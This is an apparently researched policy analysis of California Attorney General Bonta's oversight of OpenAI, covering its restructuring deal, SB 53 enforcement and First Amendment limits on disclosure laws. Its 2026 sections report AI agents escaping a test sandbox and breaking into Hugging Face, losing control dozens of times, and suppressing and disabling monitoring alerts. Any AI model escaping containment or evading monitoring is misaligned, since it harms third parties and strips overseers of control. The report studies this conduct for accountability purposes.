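OpenAI's rivals soon tried to influence Bonta. On 12 December 2024 Meta urged him to stop the conversion, according to The Markup (2025). Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran xAI, was already suing OpenAI. He wanted Bonta to join the suit or make him a "relator", a private person whom the AG allows to sue in the state's name on the public's behalf.

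In April 2025, California's attorney general refused Musk's requests to sue OpenAI. The office wrote that Musk had not shown that the suit would benefit the public. A relator normally has no personal stake, but the office wrote that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). In June the office declined to reconsider.

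The refusal is poor evidence that Bonta was protecting a local company. xAI and Meta were also based in California, so whatever he did would please one local employer and annoy another. A year later, OpenAI in turn asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Richard Posner feared that companies would recruit their home state's AG against competitors, and he was right here at least about what the companies wanted.

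Charities, unions and former OpenAI employees had also petitioned both AGs. In May 2025, after talks with the two offices, OpenAI gave up its original plan and agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. It needed both AGs not to object to this change.

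### The safety letter and the threat to leave

On 5 September 2025 Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of people who had talked at length with ChatGPT, including the California teenager Adam Raine. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce that requirement. They also reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review", as Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* notes.

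This gave the two AGs more leverage than the 44 who had written to the whole industry eleven days earlier. OpenAI needed the two AGs' agreement to raise money, and Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that month. Bonta was "encouraged" and told Bloomberg, in an interview that Insurance Journal republished, that Altman seemed "authentically committed" to fixing the problems. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had a motive besides users' safety.

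OpenAI had leverage too. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, which a $19 billion funding deal depended on. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder. In October Altman assured Bonta that the company would stay and expand, according to Asianet Newsable's account of a later *Journal* report.

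### What OpenAI promised

The two offices announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms. It is a signed contract that neither side can end alone and that a San Francisco court can enforce.

The most important terms concern safety. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. When the directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. OpenAI also has to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

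Other terms let Bonta's office monitor the company and the nonprofit. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California. The office can hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense.

SB 53 provides only for penalties and gives the AG nothing comparable. But the agreement mostly preserved existing arrangements. OpenAI's board had given the committee its authority in September 2024, and the memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The agreement doesn't let the AG halt a release, and it sets no fines.

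OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, a promise that has little to do with charity law. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs, future tax revenue and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. Bonta's public statement listed the promise among his achievements, after protecting charitable assets and prioritizing safety (the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

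### The critics' case and the offices' reasons

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California labor, philanthropic and civic groups, wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. The coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, which moved its assets to a for-profit business in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI's nonprofit instead kept about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, and nearly all the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Coalition member Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Another member, Orson Aguilar, said the deal showed how much influence a corporation could have.

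Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the safety committee would have a "pretty active role" on paper, but that its value would depend on who served on it and how close they were to the company.

Jennings said her reasons were to put safety ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control and get it a fair financial deal. The offices won a lot compared with OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. They also had legal reasons to settle. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it complied with the law and noted disputes over the extent of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. A suit to block the restructuring could have taken years and ended with a ruling that California had little say over a Delaware corporation.

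Delaware offers a rough check on the claim that Bonta was lenient in order to protect jobs. OpenAI is incorporated there but has its headquarters and most of its operations elsewhere, so Jennings had few jobs to protect. If Bonta had accepted weaker safety terms in return for the headquarters promise, her terms should have been tougher, but they were almost the same as his. The check is imperfect because the two offices negotiated together, and because Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Its governor welcomed the deal by praising OpenAI for "calling Delaware its corporate home", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

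So local economic interests were clearly part of California's negotiation. Nobody has shown that they weakened the result.

### The demand to reopen the agreement

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026 and made internal messages public. On 6 May the coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. It argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by their own financial gain, that charitable assets might have gone to investors, and that texts between Altman and Microsoft executives raised doubts about the board's independence. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the agreement was working.

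It wrote again later that month about a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, asking whether OpenAI had withheld details from Bonta's office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). By then a jury had rejected Musk's suit because he filed it too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

The coalition's case has a legal basis, because Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all the facts that mattered to his review. But the $20 billion Cerebras contract came about two months after the agreement, so Bonta would have to find out what OpenAI was already negotiating in October 2025. Reversing the restructuring would also be far harder than blocking it, since investors now hold shares in the new company.

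The coalition's own *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 concedes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for the board's makeup. In September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now do not sit on the company's board, as the agreement requires. Much of the coalition's complaint is therefore about what Bonta accepted rather than any breach by OpenAI.

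Other states raised some of the same concerns in public. On 12 May Montana's AG and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, because state pension funds might have to buy OpenAI's shares (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*, 2026). Bonta does not seem to have reopened the agreement. He may have been reluctant to, but he may also have pressed OpenAI privately at the quarterly meetings or concluded that the evidence was too weak.

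That silence had ended by November, when California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattack and named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company.

### Technology money in California's 2026 elections

*Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races in 2026 and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. Google, Meta and other tech interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in those races and helped fund half of the ten biggest-spending committees (CalMatters, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, 2026). Some of this spending was meant to influence bills on subjects other than frontier AI, such as data centers.

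The money usually went to winners, partly because it supported Democrats in safe Democratic districts, but it could also backfire. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that a committee funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million to help Jackie Elward's opponent in a North Bay Assembly race, and that Elward made the spending an issue and won.

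None of these figures includes the AG race, and they are not evidence that AI companies funded Bonta. State law capped each donor's direct contributions to a candidate for AG at $9,800 per election in 2025–26, so a donor could give Bonta at most $19,600 across the primary and general elections. Outside groups had no such limit, but they had little reason to spend on a race that Bonta won easily.

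The Secretary of State's Cal-Access database lists donations to Bonta's committees and spending by outside groups. A search should cover companies, their executives and their investors. It should also include "behested payments", which are donations that an official asks someone to make to a charity or government program. Officials must report these once they reach $5,000 from one source in a year. Bonta can't run for AG again, so money for his next campaign may matter more than past donations.

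Spending to influence legislators could still affect enforcement. Legislators decide whether Bonta's office keeps its eight SB 53 positions, and they can amend the law or order an audit of how he enforces it. A company that wanted weak enforcement might gain more from a friendly budget committee than from a donation to the attorney general.

### How much reluctance the record supports

The evidence that attorneys general generally spare home-state companies is weak. California led or moved first against Meta and Uber, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has challenged xAI and OpenAI. Washington's two absences are more suspicious, while politics explains Texas's inaction at least as well as home-state reluctance does. These cases are also well known, so they may exaggerate how often attorneys general act.

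The evidence better supports a narrower theory, that attorneys general tend to spare home-state companies when a case threatens their core business. Most of the home states' absences and delays came in antitrust cases, where a loss could force a company to change its core business or break up, though California took part early in the antitrust suit against Meta. Home states were more willing to act over children's safety or workers' rights. If so, local loyalty should matter little in a suit over a missing SB 53 document, which carries a small penalty, and most when the attorney general considers asking a judge to stop a company from training or testing models.

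From January 2027, New York will provide a better test. It will have nearly the same law as California and a Democratic AG with a secure seat, but far fewer frontier developers are based there. A developer that ignores its published framework could break both states' laws. If James sued several companies for this and Bonta didn't, that would be real evidence of home-state reluctance. One such case wouldn't be enough, because New York's higher penalties for repeat violations and shorter reporting deadline also give James more reason to sue, and Google and Meta employ thousands of people in Manhattan.

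## Responses to OpenAI's security incidents in 2026

Bonta twice had reason in 2026 to consider using SB 53 against OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model in breach of its own safety framework, and he took no known public action. In July, the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems, and he sued within four months, though under older laws. Because both episodes involved the same official, company and new law, they are the closest thing yet to a direct test of how an AG uses this discretion.

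### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

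OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

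The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one fell short. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, did not find the documents ambiguous. He said OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release.

This would have been a hard first case, because Bonta would have had to persuade a judge to prefer his reading of a document that OpenAI wrote, about an ability that nobody can measure well. But he also had a good reason to bring it. If a company can decide what its framework means in a report it issues on release day, the duty to follow the framework has little force.

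The AG's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety and transparency, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No later public response is known. Bonta may have investigated privately, or decided that OpenAI's reading was defensible. He may also have had nobody to assign, since his office had requested funding for SB 53 staff only from July onward.

If the one-year limit on statutory penalties applies, a claim over the release will expire in early February 2027 unless OpenAI has agreed to extend the deadline.

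### The break-in and the first responses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face discovered the attack.

| Date in 2026 | State and AG's party | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Iowa and 14 other states (all R) | Told OpenAI to preserve records and stop some tests |
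| 24 August | Alabama (R) | Announced a subpoena |
| By early September | Montana (R), leading a multistate group | Began an inquiry |
| By early September | California (D) | Announced a formal investigation |
| End of September | California (D) | Served a subpoena |
| 14 October | Seven Republican AGs and Arizona's Democrat | Sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT and children |
| 16 November | California (D) | Sued over the break-in and similar incidents |

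The August letter came less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories, all Republicans according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, told OpenAI to keep 11 kinds of records and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it could run them safely. They pointed in general terms to consumer-protection and data-privacy laws as their legal authority.

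Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, one of the signatories, said he was acting "as both Attorney General and a parent", according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The letter did not commit its signatories to bring a case. Seven of the 15 now have suits against OpenAI, but Florida filed in June, before the break-in, and the other six belong to the October group, which mainly concerns harm to children. Alabama has issued a subpoena. The remaining seven have taken no known public step of their own, though some may be working with Montana.

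In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the incident an "AI lab leak" and said he wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) lists the sender as Katherine Robertson, his chief counsel, who was then running to succeed him. The subpoena gave her a prominent case to campaign on, but chief counsels also handle subpoenas routinely.

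Republicans acted first in public, but their offices may not have been the first to start work. Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. No Democrats signed the August letter, but this is weak evidence that they lacked interest, because Iowa's office may not have asked them to sign.

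Bonta's investigation then widened as the problem grew. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI said on 30 September that it had notified 100 outside organizations of "misaligned activity" by its models. Reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation appeared the same day. Bonta announced his subpoena at about the same time. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the rest of the AI industry's compliance with California law.

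### What Bonta alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a weak environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped.

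In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested models under strict control and constant monitoring while it was breaking its own internal policies.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to the AG's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so an agent that briefly reached a blocked website and one that attacked a government database might each count once. The 100 notices do not help much, because they count the organizations OpenAI contacted rather than the incidents.

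The repetition still matters legally because Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's conduct, and a judge has more reason to do that if the danger is continuing. A single break-in that ended in July would be a weaker basis for such an order.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company allegedly provided little in response to his subpoenas and refused to detail every incident it knew about. Robertson had made a similar complaint in September about OpenAI's response to Alabama's subpoena. The accusation is more believable because it comes from offices of opposite parties, though both were preparing for a fight with the company. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas before suing, but a lawsuit put more pressure on OpenAI.

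Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants penalties, court orders and the surrender of any profits OpenAI made from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

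Pusateri is partly right. Anthropic had also disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, and other developers' silence does not prove that their models never have, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed in July. If AGs sue only the companies whose failures become public, other companies have a reason not to disclose theirs. But being one of several offenders is rarely a defense, and Bonta's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little.

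### Whether SB 53 is in the case

The complaint's caption cites two laws, the unfair competition law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the opening paragraphs, and neither Boone's account of the suit nor Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) mentions it.

Bonta is probably not seeking SB 53's own penalties, because lawyers normally name the statutes they are suing under in the caption, and this caption omits SB 53. But he could still cite a breach of SB 53 in the unfair competition claim to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful", and the caption would look the same. The caption and introduction don't show whether he does.

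Two of his allegations, that OpenAI broke its own policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards, resemble violations of SB 53. To prove violations, he would have to show that the broken policies were part of the published framework and that the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

### Why Bonta may have preferred the older laws

In his public statements about the suit, Bonta has discussed the danger but not his choice of statute, so his reasons for that choice have to be inferred. He could have sued under all three laws, so his reasons for including the older ones are best considered separately from his reasons for leaving out SB 53.

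#### Gaps in SB 53

A claim that OpenAI failed to report the break-in would be hard to win. KQED concludes that SB 53 did not require a report, because the break-in injured nobody and happened during the kind of test that the law excludes.

KQED is probably right about the break-in, but the exclusion may be narrower than it suggests. A model's deception of its own developer can be reportable even if it causes no injury, and the law exempts only tests designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so a state lawyer could argue that the exemption does not apply. The lawyer would then have to prove both the deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, a heavy burden for the first case under a new law.

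A later disclosure might fit the definition better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this during ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not apply. Incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside OpenAI and the state government is likely to know whether the company filed one about it.

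State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished. California's legislature could add break-ins that injure nobody to the list of reportable incidents. New York would need to do the same, since its amended RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition.

These gaps explain why Bonta might avoid a claim about reporting, but not why he would leave out a claim that OpenAI had ignored its framework, since that claim requires no injury.

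#### Penalties and court orders

SB 53's low maximum penalty is a weaker explanation than it first seems. If a court treated each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million under SB 53, at $1 million per violation, and $200,000 under the unfair competition law, at $2,500 per violation.

The older law would bring larger penalties than SB 53 only if the court counted each misled customer, rather than each incident, as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, 32,000 misled customers would bring $80 million in penalties, and ChatGPT has far more users than that. A court might refuse to count violations that way, and it might also refuse to treat every loss of control as a breach of SB 53. Either way, the cap on SB 53 penalties is no reason to leave them out, since Bonta could have sought penalties under both laws.

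A much better reason to use the older laws is that they allow court orders, whereas a fine under SB 53 would not make OpenAI's test environments any safer.

Nuisance law also fits these facts better than it fits most product cases. The opioid case that Oklahoma's highest court rejected involved a drug that the company had sold and other people had used, whereas the danger here came from OpenAI's own testing. California's courts have also been more receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's repeated claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly" would help him meet a similar standard. But no appeals court seems to have decided whether testing an AI model can be a nuisance, so the nuisance claim carries its own legal risk.

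#### Constitutional risk and missing evidence

If Bonta had sought SB 53's penalties, OpenAI could have challenged the law by arguing that it compels speech or is preempted by federal law. If California had lost, it could have been unable to enforce the law against any frontier developer. A careful lawyer would see that a dispute over nuisance law puts much less at stake.

There is no direct evidence that this worried Bonta's office. OpenAI had also said publicly that it complied with SB 53, so it might have preferred to dispute the facts. If SB 53 is part of the unfair competition claim, leaving the law out of the caption does little to protect it.

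The office may simply not have had proof yet that OpenAI departed from its framework. That claim depends on internal records, and Bonta says the company withheld such details. A claim about a misleading statement is easier to plead because the statement is already public.

Document discovery in the case should help test this explanation. Under the one-year limit, Bonta has until about July 2027 to seek SB 53 penalties for what OpenAI did in July 2026, though judges sometimes allow a claim to be added later if it rests on the same facts. If he adds an SB 53 claim after getting the records, missing evidence was probably the obstacle, but constitutional caution will look more likely if he finds a clear breach of the framework and still doesn't add the claim.

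For now, the wish for a court order best explains why the older laws are in the case. SB 53's absence from the caption is harder to explain, but gaps in coverage and a lack of evidence seem more likely reasons than the cap on penalties.

### Why the suit came after the election

Bonta sued 13 days after voters re-elected him. The timing raises the suspicion that he had the complaint ready and waited. He might have wanted to avoid provoking technology companies while they were spending heavily on California's elections, or to avoid the accusation that he was suing to win votes.

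But his earlier conduct does not look cautious. He announced the investigation about two months before the election and publicized the subpoena about five weeks before it. A candidate who feared OpenAI or its investors would have done both more quietly. He also had little to fear, as his 31-point win confirmed. The AGs who sued OpenAI in October, less than three weeks before the election, did not treat such a suit as a risk either.

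Bonta filed the suit about ten weeks after announcing the investigation, which was quick by the usual standards. The states took far longer to sue Meta, and Florida was only slightly faster in suing OpenAI.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued about seven weeks later, partly because of how the company had responded. To sue before the election, he would have had to decide within five weeks that OpenAI was not cooperating. The complaint also uses a research report that OpenAI published around early November about how more capable models become harder to supervise, so the lawyers were still adding material around the time of the vote.

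The normal pace of an investigation is therefore enough to explain the date. A short delay for political reasons is still possible, because an office can hold a nearly finished complaint for two weeks without outsiders noticing. Dated drafts and the letters between the lawyers would show whether this happened. If Bonta had sued two weeks before the election, critics could have used the date against him just as easily.

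After suing OpenAI, California's attorney general told readers of his weekly newsletter on 22 November that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Publicizing the suit fits the theory that AGs seek credit, but almost any AG would publicize a case this large.

### How much one lawsuit can prove

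Bonta's suit, though only one case, disproves the claim that an elected AG would never sue a leading frontier developer based in his own state over how it tests its models unless an incident had killed someone. It also counts against the idea that AGs spare local companies when a case threatens a company's core business, because a court order on testing could slow OpenAI's development of new models. A mild settlement would weaken that evidence.

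One case cannot show how often AGs will do this. The break-in was about as favorable an occasion as an AG could get, with a famous company, an identifiable victim, months of news coverage and a public admission that the agents were OpenAI's. Ambition, public opinion and the staff's habit of using consumer law could each explain the suit. Only the theory of conflict with Washington fit somewhat poorly, because it predicted that a Democratic AG would use SB 53 to defend the state's authority, and Bonta did not put the law in the caption.

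Bonta took no known public action over the disputed breach of a document alleged in February, which had hurt nobody, but he sued within four months over an attack that had a victim. This is consistent with visible harm driving his decisions to enforce. But the February accusation was also legally weaker, and it came before the budget year in which his office sought staff for SB 53, so the lack of a victim may not be why he didn't sue.

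A clearer test of how Bonta uses his discretion would be an SB 53 violation that is easy to prove and hurts nobody, such as a large developer publishing no framework at all. If he enforced the law then, he would be doing so without a dramatic incident to support the case. If he did nothing for a year, he could not blame OpenAI's ambiguous wording or the gaps in the reporting rules.

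## Court rulings on free speech and AI disclosure laws

If Bonta or James sued a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, the developer could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the state from requiring one. The amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Lawyers call a legal duty to publish information "compelled disclosure". If a judge finds that such a duty violates the First Amendment, the state can lose the power to enforce it against anyone.

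Since 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked all or part of four of the state's disclosure laws. None of the four concerned AI, but two required companies to assess risks, as SB 53 does.

### How judges review a compelled disclosure

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges use, and the choice of test often decides the case.

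| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial public interest, without an undue burden | Most laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The disclosure is commercial but does not qualify for *Zauderer* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Hard to predict |
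| Strict scrutiny | The disclosure is not commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

A judge first asks whether the speech is commercial. Advertising clearly is, because it proposes a sale. Courts disagree about what else counts, and a report on catastrophic risk is very different from an advertisement. If the speech is commercial, the judge then asks whether the required disclosures are limited to uncontroversial facts.

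The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement said clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding accurate information about its service.

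The Court made the *Zauderer* test harder to use in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Companies have since argued that even a scientific dispute makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. But it later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree at least as much about whether an AI model could help kill 50 people, so a developer could make the same argument against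 SB 53.

### Three rulings against California

The first law, AB 587, required social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service and send the AG a report twice a year. Companies had to explain in the report how their policies addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, according to FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Elon Musk's X Corp. sued on 8 September 2023, and a federal judge refused to block the law that December, according to Tech Policy Press' *X v. Bonta*.

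In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on politically charged categories that the state had chosen. It also held that the reporting rules would probably fail strict scrutiny. The court suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

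Bonta then settled instead of continuing to defend the reports. According to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the state conceded that three of the law's provisions violated the First Amendment and paid $345,576 toward X's legal costs, and X dropped its challenge to the rest. The duty to post terms of service survived. Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) dates the final judgment to 4 March 2025.

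In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a law on children's safety online. Before launching a product that children were likely to use, a business had to write an assessment of the risks to them and a plan to reduce those risks. It had to give the assessment to the AG on request but did not have to publish it. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that the law made businesses judge which content was harmful. The court agreed that the law forced businesses to "opine on" that subject, applied strict scrutiny and blocked both requirements.

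An SB 53 framework also contains a risk assessment and a plan for reducing risk. But the *NetChoice* court said a duty to report other kinds of risk to the government might be acceptable. It objected because the risk in question was children seeing speech the state disliked. SB 53 mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A developer could reply that a model's advice on making a weapon is speech too, though that is a much less sympathetic example than a social media post.

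The newest ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is probably the most useful guide to SB 53. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws and distinguished facts from forecasts. The first law requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California require figures for a company's own operations and the energy it buys. It treated these disclosures as commercial speech that would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because they "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). But the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions probably failed strict scrutiny, because those figures described other people's conduct.

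The second law would have required companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court found the law as a whole likely unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the reports required predictions about legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, along with judgments about how climate change should influence a company's strategy. The court regarded these as subjective opinions on a contested political subject.

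This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case proceeds, so it does not settle whether either law is constitutional. WilmerHale expected a request, due around 23 November, for a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, and thought Supreme Court review was possible. The trial judge must decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can stand without the part about suppliers and customers, and California could lose the whole emissions law if it can't.

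### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their models. Musk's xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, was too vague and took its trade secrets without payment. xAI called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

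Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models, and suggested that they might be factual and uncontroversial. But he declined to apply *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court had used that test only for misleading advertising. He instead applied intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for the state to satisfy.

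Bernal thought it was too early to decide whether AB 2013 demanded more than necessary. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), xAI had not shown that it was likely to win because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". Better evidence from xAI could therefore change the result.

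xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's reply in July 2026 argued that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That month a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) in a brief supporting the state. So did the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, which argued in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large AI companies control most of the information about their own systems.

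On 18 November xAI asked the appeals court to reverse Bernal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The climate ruling, issued nine days before that request, probably helps California in this case because a training-data summary, like a report of a company's own emissions, describes what the company has already done in its own operations. A win for California would protect the factual parts of SB 53 but wouldn't settle whether the state can require forecasts. A loss would be worse for SB 53, because a court that rejected a requirement to publish a general list of data sources would be unlikely to accept a requirement to publish an account of catastrophic risk.

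### A different result in New York

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media companies to report how they moderate much the same subjects that California's AB 587 covers. X Corp. sued James in 2025 and called the reporting rules "a carbon copy" of California's, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*. The company also complained that New York's legislature had not revisited the law after the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

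Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters that Judge John Cronan in Manhattan dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026, rejecting X's First Amendment argument. James won a case over rules very similar to those Bonta had given up.

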